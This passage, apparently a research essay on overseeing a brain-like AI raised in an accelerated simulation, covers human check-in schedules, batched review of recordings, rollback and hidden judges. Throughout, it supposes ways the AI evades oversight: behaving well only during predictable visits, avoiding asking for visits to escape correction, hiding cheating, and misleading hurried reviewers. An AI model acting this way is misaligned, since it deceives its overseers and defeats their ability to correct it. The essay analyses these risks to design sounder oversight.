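A University of Washington press release quoted Kuhl as saying that infants can learn these sounds "only if the language is produced by a human". Similarly, *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes hearing children whose deaf parents tried unsuccessfully to teach them spoken English through television. But babies can learn some things from recordings, without live contact. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes infants of eight to ten months who recovered the ability to tell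 apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. It also describes one-year-olds who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD their parents played at home during everyday activities.

Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) tested whether young children learn less from video because of the screen itself or because the person on it doesn't respond to them. They taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged between two and two and a half, some in person, some over video chat, and some with a recording of a video chat with another child. The toddlers taught in person or over video chat learned the verbs, but those shown the recording did not. The study is small, but it suggests that a screen doesn't hinder learning as long as the person on it responds to the child. That would help developers, whose staff could hardly meet a simulated child except through a screen.

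### Why a live partner might help

These results have several explanations, which have quite different implications for how much live contact an AI needs. One is that a live person makes the learner care. Kuhl and her colleagues point to studies of songbirds. White-crowned sparrows reject another species' song on tape but learn it from a live tutor. Yet young zebra finches can learn a song from a machine if they have to press a key to hear it. Taking an active part may be enough for the finches. If AIs are similar, developers could let the AI choose its own videos and give it a strong curiosity about people, and they would need hardly any live contact to make it care.

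Another possibility is that a partner shows the learner what matters. Natural speech contains tens of thousands of syllables, and a baby does not know which differences are important. Adults help by looking at the thing they are naming. *How relevant is social interaction in second language learning?* adds that they exaggerate and linger over whatever is crucial. The speakers on Kuhl's DVDs did much of this, but they could not notice where a particular baby was looking and adjust. Labelled video might show an AI what matters if the people writing the labels could predict what would confuse it.

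It is also possible that responsive contact opens a gate in the brain. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* discusses the idea that live exchange may tune a baby's hearing, beyond the effect of the sounds the baby hears. In that case no recording could replace live contact, however engaging or well labelled. But opening the gate might not take much contact. The babies in the Mandarin group had five hours, and five hours of slowed contact would lengthen a week-long run by less than 3%.

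### From babies to an AI's values

The babies in these experiments learned to tell two consonants apart. Nobody tested whether they came to like Mandarin speakers or care what happened to them. A child can notice that another child is crying without caring, and the difficulty in giving an AI good values is getting it to care. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how many hours of contact a sense of fairness requires. People may also learn more from recordings as they grow up. Older children pick up words from television, and adults change their moral views because of novels and films.

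Results from babies also may not carry over to machines. Byrnes distinguishes two ways of arguing that an AI with human social instincts would be safe. The first requires the AI to be like a human in every respect, so that whatever is true of humans is true of it. It won't be, because it will probably grow up without a human body or community, and programmers will have copied its instincts imperfectly. The second is to understand exactly how instincts and experience combine to produce moral feelings and reason from there, which he describes as a whole textbook that nobody has written yet. Without that understanding, a finding about babies is only a hint. If evolution gave babies a gate that opens for live people, a brain-like AI will have one only if its programmers put it there, knowingly or by accident.

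The babies who watched DVDs heard 50% more Mandarin than the babies with live speakers, from the same people, but showed no detectable benefit. This evidence is only suggestive, but developers who raise an AI on video could likewise supply thousands of hours of excellent examples without changing its motives.

The developers could check for this by copying the learner, which child psychologists can't do. Suppose they make three copies of the young AI from the same saved state. The first has five hours of slowed conversation with a person, the second gets a recording of that conversation, and the third gets nothing. All three then live through five more subjective years without human contact, which takes about 44 hours at a speed-up of a thousand. Human judges whom the AIs don't know about, like those in Cannell's simulations, could score how each one treats weaker companions. Chance events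 would make even identical copies develop differently, so the developers would need several copies in each group. If the copies that got the recording turned out as kind as those that had the conversation, the developers could save their live hours for questions and corrections. They would have to repeat the comparison whenever they changed the drives, because a new drive might respond only to live people even if the old one did not.

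## Scheduling check-ins

Developers who have seventeen and a half hours of live contact available still have to decide when to use them. They could hold check-ins at fixed intervals, wait for a warning sign or a request from the AI, or use most of the hours while it is young. The best choice depends on how quickly the AI's values change between check-ins and on whether early experience has a more lasting effect than later experience.

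### What happens at a check-in

Developers first save a checkpoint, a copy of the AI's complete state from which they can later resume training. They then slow the AI to human speed, and someone spends time with it, perhaps joining a game or asking why it fell out with a friend. If the staff are satisfied with what they see, the AI returns to full speed. If they aren't, they can talk the problem over with it, give it different companions, or go back to an earlier checkpoint and let it live through the same period under different conditions.

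Going back a subjective year wastes 8.8 hours of real time at a speed-up of a thousand, so developers would want to know exactly when a fault began. If they saved a checkpoint every subjective day, they could run the one from the middle of the year, talk to that younger AI, and then do the same with whichever half of the year contains the start of the fault. Nine conversations would be enough to find the right day, provided the fault stays visible once it has appeared. If a mind takes up 10 gigabytes, as Byrnes estimates, a year of checkpoints would fit on one 4-terabyte drive.

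In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge used part of this procedure on small language models. At regular points in training, they copied the model, measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, and threw the copy away, so the test never affected the original. Developers could test a brain-like AI the same way, by talking to a copy.

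The original could keep running at full speed while someone talks to the copy for an hour. The test takes no extra clock time unless the copy seems to have a problem, in which case the developers return to the checkpoint and lose an hour of training. But the original learns nothing from the conversation unless developers merge the copy back into it, so they would still need slowed contact with the original for teaching, corrections and anything that depends on Approval Reward.

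### How far values can drift between visits

Two simple models show how much the interval matters. Both are illustrative, because nobody knows how a brain-like AI's values would drift.

Suppose each day's experience nudges the AI's values in a random direction. If a check-in corrects the AI completely, the expected squared error *t* years later is *vt*, where *v* is the rate of drift. Over an interval of *T* years between check-ins, the squared error averages *vT*/2. Doubling the interval therefore doubles the average squared error and makes the typical error about 41% larger.

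If the AI drifts at a constant rate, evenly spaced visits give the lowest average error for a given number of visits. If the rate changes, the best visit frequency is proportional to the square root of the drift rate. An AI that drifts four times as fast in early childhood as it does later should get visits twice as often during that period.

Developers mainly care about the adult AI because that is the version they will copy. If values only drifted at random and each check-in corrected them completely, only the last check-in would affect the adult's values, and developers could save all their hours of human contact for the end. Earlier check-ins matter more if errors grow or become harder to correct.

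An AI's errors might well grow between check-ins. For example, an AI that gets away with cheating may choose friends who cheat, and conclude from their behaviour that everyone does it. Suppose errors double every subjective year, and each check-in cuts them to a tenth of the level developers can tolerate. *T* subjective years after a check-in, the error is 0.1 × 2^*T* times the tolerable level, so it reaches the limit when *T* is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 years. That is 29 hours of clock time at a speed-up of 1,000 and 12 days at a speed-up of 100.

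| Error left by each check-in, as a share of the tolerable level | Longest interval | Clock time at *S* = 1,000 | Clock time at *S* = 100 | Check-ins in twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1 year | 8.8 hours | 3.7 days | 20 |
| A tenth | 3.3 years | 29 hours | 12 days | 6 |
| A hundredth | 6.6 years | 58 hours | 24 days | 3 |

Seventeen and a half hours would allow six check-ins of almost three hours each. It's unclear whether anyone could, in one check-in, find and correct 90% of what had gone wrong in a mind over the previous three years. If people corrected only half, they would need twenty check-ins of 53 minutes each.

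If each check-in left a tenth as much error, the time until the next one would only double, from 3.3 years to 6.6. Developers would gain just as much by slowing the growth of errors so that they doubled every two years instead of every year, for example by moving the AI away from friends who cheat.

Missing a check-in is also much worse when errors compound. If values wander at random, skipping one check-in doubles the squared error by the time of the next. If errors double every year, the error is ten times the limit by then, and the next check-in has to shrink it a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The data-rate theorem in control theory gives the minimum rate of information needed to keep such errors within bounds.

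### Choosing what to talk about

Someone who meets the AI every three subjective years can discuss only a tiny part of what it has done. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*. Their program sends each prompt in a stream to one of several language models, but it can get ratings of the answers only a limited number of times. With a budget of *m* ratings for *T* prompts, it asks for a rating about once every *T*/*m* prompts.

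The program can request a rating for any unrated prompt so far, not just the latest. It picks the one that would reduce its uncertainty most, which is roughly the one least like those already rated. Each prompt is represented as a list of *d* numbers, *x*. The program adds up the matrices *xx*ᵀ for the rated prompts, then picks the unrated prompt whose matrix, when added, makes the determinant of the total largest.

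Wei and colleagues proved that the program's total loss, compared with always choosing the best model, grows no faster than *dT*/√*m*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Developers would need four times as many ratings to halve this bound. Asking at regular intervals was nearly as good as following a plan made with all the prompts known in advance.

In a simulation with 60,000 prompts and six language models, Wei and colleagues compared this method, which can look back at earlier prompts, with one that always asked about the current prompt. When each rating covered only the model that had answered, looking back reduced the loss by 5% with 1,000 ratings and by 28% with 10,000. When each rating covered all six models, looking back made little difference, and with 1,000 ratings it did slightly worse. An upbringing is more like the first case, because people see what the AI did but not what it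 would have done otherwise.

A visitor could follow the same rule by searching the record for incidents unlike the ones people have already discussed. If three visitors have talked to the AI about cheating, the fourth might ask how it treated a friend who was no longer useful to it. But the rule needs some adjustment because it depends on the right answers staying the same, and the AI is changing. An incident from two years ago may reflect a character it no longer has.

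### When the AI asks for a visit

Developers could reserve some of their hours for check-ins that respond to events. A monitoring program might trigger one when the AI suddenly changes its habits or its friends begin to avoid it. The AI could also ask for a visit, which would be useful because it knows things about its situation that observers can't see.

People may ignore such requests, even when they are behaving sensibly. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to give way, but its operator can't see this. A safe grab gains her 430 points and a dangerous one loses her 840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so she expects to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points by trusting the robot. She would step in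 only if she put the chance of danger above about 34%. The robot doesn't ask for help, because asking loses 100 points and it can predict that she would let it go ahead anyway, and the stack falls.

The operator's mistake is to ignore the information in a request. If she and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has found a hazard, a request raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grab however much she trusted the robot beforehand. Asking is worthwhile for the robot if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that she is the kind of person who would want to stop it.

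Tong therefore suggests keeping requests scarce enough to be credible and informative. Staff would soon learn to ignore a young AI that called for a person whenever it felt unsure. Developers might instead allow it two requests per subjective year. If each visit took ten minutes, forty requests would take less than seven of the seventeen and a half hours.

Tong also considers an operator who ignores the first request but takes later ones seriously. The robot then accepts a penalty for making a request that does no immediate good so that the operator will listen next time. Otherwise she has to learn from accidents, which in a childhood could mean that the AI hurts several companions before anyone worries. All of these results assume that the robot and the operator want the same outcome, but a check-in on an AI's values is supposed to test that assumption.

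### Early contact or even spacing

*How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) describes the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which provides the best human evidence on timing. The project recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from the city's six institutions for young children, where they had little individual care. Researchers placed a randomly chosen half with foster families, while the rest continued in care as usual.

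Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 of the children at age 18 and found that those assigned to foster families scored 9 IQ points higher on average than the others. But the two groups together still scored about 26 points below Romanians of the same age who had never lived in an institution.

The evidence that earlier placement was better is weaker. Nelson and colleagues report that children had better language skills if they joined a family before 15 months of age, and more secure attachments if they joined one before 24 months. Children placed before 24 months also had higher IQs at four and a half, but this advantage had disappeared by ages 8 and 12. At 18, IQ was about 0.8 points lower for each month of delay, a result of borderline statistical significance. Foster care reduced psychiatric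 symptoms, with no sign that the age of placement mattered.

The researchers chose at random which children would get a family, but not at what age. Children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, and *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that studies like this have difficulty separating the effects of age and time spent there. Humphreys and colleagues found the largest lasting gains among children who stayed with the same foster family. The project supports starting contact early and continuing it, though IQ is a poor guide to kindness. It didn't test a burst of early contact followed by years without any.

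Poor early training can also do lasting damage to artificial networks. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained an image classifier on blurred pictures and then on clear ones. If the blur lasted more than about 40 to 60 passes through the pictures, the network made up to three times as many mistakes, even after 160 more passes through clear ones. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports similar critical periods in a much simpler kind of network. A brain-like AI might therefore have them even if no programmer designed them in.

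An AI may not have to learn its values early. When Achille and colleagues turned the early pictures upside down or scrambled their labels, the networks recovered fully. Learning what to call good or bad may be like learning labels, but recognising that a friend is upset may be more like seeing detail, and an AI that missed this early on might never become good at it. Achille and colleagues also found that early pictures of pure noise did less harm than blurred ones, because blur trained the network to do without fine detail. If social learning is similar, an AI whose first companions approved of everything it did might be harder to correct than one that had no companions at all.

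Scarce contact is risky because developers may be tempted to replay a few early conversations thousands of times. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, they updated the robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 moments of experience alone. The network never recovered, even after almost a million new moments. In another experiment, a fresh network learned quickly from the experience a failing one had gathered, so the failing network had lost the ability to learn from data that was still useful.

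Nikishin and colleagues got better results by periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping its stored experience. Developers would hesitate to do this to an AI whose character they liked. According to the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers now focus less on overlearning from early data and more on measurable faults, such as units that stop responding and connection strengths that grow too large.

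If an AI gradually loses its ability to learn, late corrections may not work well. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues repeatedly trained language models on eight languages in turn, and all the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. Larger models lasted longer still, but by less than their extra size would suggest.

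Experiments with sudden changes may overstate how much a network's ability to learn would decline over a childhood, where most change is gradual. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), Liu and Mou found that networks kept their ability to learn for much longer when one task blended gradually into the next. However, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw some decline even when they mixed the languages together throughout training.

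Current language models also provide some indirect evidence that starting as early as possible isn't always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested adding material on refusing harmful requests, and on why they are harmful, at different points in a model's training. The model first given this material a fifth of the way through was the safest in ordinary use after some further training on mathematics. But starting at the beginning worked best when a search procedure used the model's own warning markers to discard unsafe text. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers, which comes after a model has learned language, generally sets its values, and that later training on people's preferences rarely changes them.

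This evidence favours giving the AI extra contact early on, once it can follow what people say, and then visiting it throughout its childhood. Developers shouldn't use all the contact time early. If errors doubled every year and the last visit, at age five, left the AI with a tenth of the tolerable error, its error would be more than 3,000 times the tolerable level by age twenty. For example, developers might use five hours in the first few years after the AI learns to talk, seven and a half hours on six later check-ins, and the remaining five hours on thirty ten-minute visits in response to warnings or requests.

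### How schedules fail

An AI can go wrong between visits and seem fine when someone arrives. If check-ins come every 3.3 subjective years, a month-long fault has only about a 1 in 40 chance of overlapping with one. The AI may have bullied a companion for that month, and the visitor will learn of it only from the AI, the companion, or a review of the recordings.

The AI may also learn to behave well only during visits. Approval Reward could make this worse, because pleasing the visitor feels good whatever the AI does afterwards. Visits at predictable times, or always in the same setting, make the pattern easier to learn. Wei and colleagues note a related weakness in always asking about the current prompt, because a program can keep making mistakes indefinitely if those prompts have nothing in common with the rest.

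Irregular timing would help and needn't have large drawbacks. Developers could vary each interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times its usual length. If the AI's values wander at random, this raises the average squared error by only about 8%. If errors double every year, no interval can exceed 3.3 years, so the average interval has to fall to 2.2 years and developers need about nine visits instead of six. They could also test copies of the AI in situations that don't look like visits.

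An AI's requests for check-ins are least reliable when its values have changed. An AI that has come to think cheating is fine will see no reason to report that it cheats, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. It may also deliberately avoid asking for visits if it has learned that they lead to corrections it doesn't want. Developers therefore need some triggers that the AI can't control, such as complaints from other simulated children, and some check-ins that happen without any trigger.

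Automatic triggers can waste scarce contact time on false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks each of the 7,300 days in a twenty-year childhood and wrongly flags 1% of them. Spending ten minutes on each of the 73 false alarms would take about twelve hours, more than two-thirds of the available contact time. The monitor should also pause the AI as soon as it raises an alarm. Otherwise, an AI running at a thousand times human speed would live through about three and a half days in the five minutes a staff member might take to reach a desk.

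The people who do the check-ins also get tired. Suppose an upbringing starts at nine on a Monday morning, with 29 hours before each three-hour check-in. The second check-in begins at ten on Wednesday night and the third at six on Friday morning. Developers can work in shifts, or pause the AI overnight and accept a longer run.

Tiredness makes people more willing to trust the AI without checking. In Tong's example, overseeing the robot takes the operator no effort. If it took 100 points of effort, by Tong's formula she would step in only when she estimated the danger at above 42%, instead of 34%. A long series of pleasant visits would also lower a reviewer's estimate of the danger, so the AI would get the least scrutiny after behaving well for years. Developers could keep reviewers alert by occasionally giving them a copy with a known fault, without telling them which one it is, and recording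 how often they notice.

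## Reviewing recorded behaviour in batches

A check-in uses up clock time because the AI has to run at human speed while someone talks to it. Reviewers can watch a recording without slowing the AI down, so batched review takes labour but doesn't lengthen the run. With thirty reviewers on duty at all times, a team could put in about 5,000 hours during a week-long upbringing and continue after it ended.

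Someone who watches a recording of the AI cheating at a game can't ask why it cheated or see how it responds to her answer. Review gives the AI no practice with people, and it can't trigger Approval Reward unless someone later tells the AI what the reviewers thought. It is useful for finding mistakes that people can then correct, and for seeing how the AI behaves when no visitor is there.

### From recording to verdict

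Recording is the easy step because the simulation already calculates where everyone is and what they do. Developers can save this data and let reviewers watch any scene from any angle. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell expects human judges to search and compare agents' thoughts as well as their actions, but warns that examining the thoughts behind every important decision may take too many resources.

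Developers then have to choose what people will watch. Twenty years of sixteen-hour days contain about 7 million minutes, which would take one person 58 years of full-time work to watch at normal speed. Close study takes far longer. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* reports that one minute of audio from a young child's day at home can take one to two hours to transcribe by hand. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* mentions a set of 20 hours that took four teams three years to annotate. Reviewers of an AI would seldom need that much detail, but they would often need to know what came before a remark to tell whether it was cruel.

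If a program summarises each day in a page that takes two minutes to read, people can read the summaries of all 7,300 days in 243 hours. But a summary might mention that the AI won a board game with a friend and leave out how it won. Reviewers should therefore compare some summaries with the recordings, and developers shouldn't let the AI write its own summaries.

A reviewer then judges what the AI did, and ideally notes which moment was wrong and why. Developers can use the verdict to reward or penalise the AI, ask the next visitor to discuss it with the AI, or restore the AI to a checkpoint from before the act. They can also keep the verdict only as evidence, or use it to train a reward model.

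### Choosing at random or by suspicion

Suppose reviewers watch 3,000 minutes chosen at random, which takes 50 hours, and find no fault. If a fraction *p* of the AI's minutes contain a fault, the chance of seeing none in *n* random minutes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*, or 0.1% here. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

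A rate of 0.1% still allows about 7,000 faulty minutes. If the AI had been cruel for a minute a day throughout its childhood, it would have had a 5% chance of passing this test. The test is even worse at catching rare but serious acts. If the AI betrayed a friend once, in an incident lasting ten minutes, the sample has about a 1 in 230 chance of including any of it.

The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no side effects from a drug to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If reviewers notice only half the faults in the recordings they watch, finding none in 3,000 minutes is compatible with 14,000 faulty minutes overall.

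Random samples work much better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. *Quantifying Everyday Ecologies* describes researchers who wanted to know how much music babies hear. They couldn't predict when music would occur, so they listened to all 467 hours of their recordings and found 42 hours of it. A small random sample would have given a fair estimate of that total. The same sample would be much less useful for something that fills one minute in a thousand.

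To find rare faults, developers can have a monitoring program flag suspicious minutes for review. Suppose 7,000 of 7 million recorded minutes contain a fault, and the program flags 80% of those and one in every thousand of the rest. It then flags about 12,600 minutes, 44% of which contain a fault. Reviewers who watch 3,000 of the flagged minutes will see about 1,300 with faults, compared with an expected three if they watch 3,000 minutes chosen at random.

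But nobody can work out the fault rate from flagged minutes alone, because the program misses an unknown number of faults. A clear recording of cruelty proves that the AI was cruel at least once, but doesn't show how often. Even a year without flags could include faults the program wasn't built to detect. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. These reports can reveal an unknown danger, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using them to calculate how common it is.

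Automatic selection can miss a lot. The program in *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* looks for passages that software has transcribed accurately. It is right about 81% of the passages it selects, but it finds only 61% of the accurate ones. A monitor for an AI's faults would probably do worst with faults its programmers hadn't imagined. Developers with 150 hours of reviewers' time might therefore spend 100 on flagged minutes, to find things to correct, and 50 on random ones, to check how much the monitor misses.

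### When the verdict arrives late

If an AI runs 1,000 times faster than real time, the verdict from an eight-hour review reaches it eleven subjective months after the act. The delay is about a month at 100 times real time and about three days at 10 times.

Suppose the AI cheated when it was seven because it was afraid of losing a friend, and reviewers reach a verdict eleven subjective months later. By then, the AI may have lost the friend anyway, stopped cheating, or discovered that it enjoys cheating for its own sake. A penalty that was right when it cheated out of fear may not suit any of these cases. The fault may also have grown. If errors double every subjective year, this one is nearly twice as large by the time of the verdict.

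If developers penalise an AI for cheating at a game only after reviewing the recording, it may connect the penalty with whatever it is thinking about by then, such as helping someone with a puzzle. They could first remind it of the game, perhaps by showing it the recording. The penalty would then change how the AI feels about the memory, but might do little about habits it has formed since. The AI may already have become ashamed of cheating, in which case it doesn't need the penalty, or it may have learned to cheat more discreetly, in which case penalising an old, clumsy attempt may teach it to hide its cheating even better.

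Returning to a checkpoint avoids this mismatch. Developers reload the AI as it was just before the game, let it play again, and have the response ready in case it cheats. If it does, it gets the correction at once, while it is still seven and has the original motive. This takes eight hours of clock time.

Reviewing recorded behaviour in batches is usually quicker than pausing the AI for every review. Suppose a run takes 175 hours and covers twenty subjective years, with one incident to review per year, and each review takes eight hours. If the AI waits for every review, the run takes 160 hours longer. If it keeps running and developers go back only for the four most serious faults, they add 32 hours, plus any time needed for new faults in the repeated periods.

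Rollback also discards everything good from those eleven months, including skills, friendships and anything the AI learned from visitors, who will have to hold those conversations again. The AI may also have been about to outgrow the fault. Cannell expects altruism scores to go up and down during development, particularly early on, and notes that very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. If developers rewound an AI after every selfish act, it would never learn from experience how selfishness affects a friendship.

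Developers can archive the version they abandon instead of deleting it. Cannell estimated in 2022 that storing a human-sized mind of 10 terabytes would cost about $100 a year, and he would archive any agents whose lives might matter morally so that someone could revive them later. An archive would also let developers compare the two versions as they grow up, or return to the old one if the replacement turned out worse.

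Less obviously, repeated rollback raises the chance of ending up with a fault that reviewers won't notice. Suppose that from a given checkpoint the AI's next year could go in a hundred equally likely ways. Fifty are fine, forty contain a fault that reviewers will notice, and ten contain one that they won't. If developers keep going back until the reviewers are satisfied, they will end up with one of the sixty that pass, ten of which have a hidden fault. The chance of any fault has fallen from 50% to 17%, but the chance of a hidden fault has risen from 10% to 17%, and further review by the same people won't find it.

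Rollback is therefore most useful for serious faults that are likely to grow. For a small or temporary fault, developers would do better to give the verdict to the next visitor, who can ask the AI what it now thinks of its behaviour.

### Many quick judgements or a few careful ones

Reviewers with a fixed number of hours can judge many scenes quickly or a few carefully. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice for language models learning to answer yes-or-no questions. They assumed that an accurate training answer cost ten times as much as an unreliable one, which they got from a much smaller model. When the budget could buy at most 64 accurate answers, the model learned best from unreliable answers alone. A mixture worked best when the budget could buy 256 to 512 accurate answers, and accurate answers alone worked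 best from 1,024 upwards.

Suppose a careful judgement takes twenty minutes and a quick one takes two. By these figures, developers with less than about 21 hours of reviewing time should use only quick judgements, and those with more than about 340 hours should use only careful ones. These thresholds are very rough, because hurried people make different mistakes than small language models do, and learning a character is harder than learning to answer a quiz.

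When the learner is more capable, careful judgements may be the better choice even on a small budget. In the same study, 1,024 accurate examples didn't reliably bring out an 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge of a set of exam questions, but 256 brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini needed only ten to reach 92% accuracy. This is weak evidence on whether very capable AIs will learn more from each judgement, which *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* leaves as an open question. These models already had the knowledge and only had to learn which answers people wanted, whereas a young brain-like AI might have no comparable knowledge.

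Reviewers can also give more feedback each time they view something. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two long answers from a language model and mark the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, against 419 seconds for only choosing between the answers. The difference was small, probably because people had to read both answers carefully either way. The model then rewrote the passages people disliked, and CH-Wang and colleagues trained it to prefer the new versions.

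Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634 and a model trained on the bare choices 1465, which implies that people would prefer the first model's answer about 73% of the time. The difference is uncertain because it rests on 263 comparisons between seven models. Still, a person who has just spent ten minutes watching the AI at play can probably say which moment was wrong, and why, with little extra effort.

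Checkpoints can also make each judgement more informative. Developers could run eight versions of the same quarrel from one saved state and ask a reviewer to pick the one in which the AI behaved best. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends offering many candidates instead of two when human judgements are scarce, and fewer when they are plentiful. This method suits short scenes, since eight whole years would be hard to compare.

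### When reviewers can't see the difference

A reviewer may give an almost random verdict for two quite different reasons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates them with a simple model. A reviewer compares two acts, one of which is better by an amount δ. This is the difference she would see if she took in everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how strongly that difference affects her choice with the time and attention she actually has. She picks the better act with probability

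1 / (1 + e^(−βδ))

If β is zero, her choice is a coin toss however much better one act is. To tell which act is better with a chance of error no greater than α, developers need at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

independent verdicts. Suppose βδ is 0.1, so that reviewers pick the better act 52.5% of the time. Limiting the chance of error to 5% then takes at least 4 × 0.9² / 0.1² = 324 verdicts. That is a theoretical minimum, and a simple majority vote would need about 1,100.

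Because β is squared, extra care can save time overall. If reviewers spend four minutes on each comparison instead of two, and this doubles β, the minimum falls from 324 verdicts (about eleven hours of work) to 81 (about five and a half hours). Doubling the time per verdict reduces the total as long as it raises β by more than about 41%. Beyond some point, looking longer will reveal little more, and developers should collect more verdicts instead.

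Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" when δ is small. For example, the AI might share a cake in two ways that differ by a few crumbs. Reviewers will split almost evenly, and it hardly matters if they choose wrongly. A comparison is "hard because hidden" when δ is large but β is tiny. For example, the AI might comfort a friend in one recording because it is sorry for him, and in the other because it wants him to reveal a secret. The two scenes may look nearly the same, so reviewers will again split almost evenly, but this time developers need to know about the difference.

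Developers can't tell from the verdicts alone which kind of comparison it was, because β and δ affect the verdicts only through their product. Collecting more of the same verdicts doesn't help, and it can make people more confident in the wrong answer if reviewers also have a general bias, such as a liking for agents that smile. If the bias favours the worse act by 0.2 on the same scale, and βδ is still 0.1, reviewers will choose the worse act 52.5% of the time, however many of them developers ask.

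Uneven attention can also distort a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and most reviewers choose correctly in every pair. But they see the gap between the second and third options much more clearly than the other gaps, so the scores that best fit their choices put the second option first.

To find out why reviewers are split, developers could give the same comparison to a few people who have access to the AI's thoughts and far more time. If these people come to agree, the difference was hidden from the first reviewers, but if they remain split, it was probably small. The time a reviewer takes may also be informative. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, while their choices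 showed almost nothing about the size of the gap. Judging motives is very different from judging angles, but recording the time would take no extra effort.

### Reviewers misled under time limits

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that training an AI on human judgements teaches it to exploit hurried reviewers. The experiment trained a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches the model to produce answers that score well with a stand-in for human judges. People then had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program.

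The training made evaluators approve the models' work more often, though the work was hardly more accurate. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers about stories that they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and in another it rose from 47% to 70%. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier.

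Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer, and the system that scored the answers didn't see the stories at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story versions with the full text, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They no longer found the model scoring higher without becoming more accurate.

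They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, the other story version or the full programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was deliberately limited to imitate real reviewing conditions. The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary feedback makes models misleading, but they do show that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model's training has rewarded plausible answers without checking them against the facts.

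Batched review could easily recreate those conditions. A reviewer who reads only a summary of the game, or hears only the AI's account of it, is much like a scoring system that never saw the story. If her verdicts shape the AI, it may learn to give good accounts of bad behaviour. Developers should let reviewers open the full recording at any time, and plant some known faults to measure how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers missed faults as often as these evaluators missed wrong programs, 3,000 minutes judged clean would be compatible with about 10,000 faulty minutes at the lower miss rate and 13,500 at the higher one.

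### Judges the AI doesn't know about

The hidden judges in Cannell's simulations work in random panels, and developers combine the panels' scores. World designers steer the agents into situations where their choices greatly affect others. In the most extreme test, an agent that has won power over its world must choose between keeping that power at everyone else's expense and giving up its life to bring the others back. Developers could also show the losers several such worlds, each with a different winner, and let them choose which to live in.

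The agents never receive their scores, so they have no human audience to impress. But Cannell worries that even an agent that had never heard of computers might come to believe in a god who rewards good behaviour after death, and behave well for that reason. He would design worlds without such religions, or with gods who judge people by arbitrary rules unrelated to kindness.

This secrecy prevents the judges from correcting anyone, and it is also hard to combine with check-ins. As soon as a visitor mentions a game that took place when she wasn't there, the AI learns that somebody watches it. Developers could avoid this by letting visitors discuss only what they have seen in person or what the AI tells them, but they would then lose much of the benefit of review. They could instead use recordings freely when raising the AI, and secretly judge only copies living in worlds that no visitor has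 entered. A copy that remembers the visitors might still suspect that they were watching.

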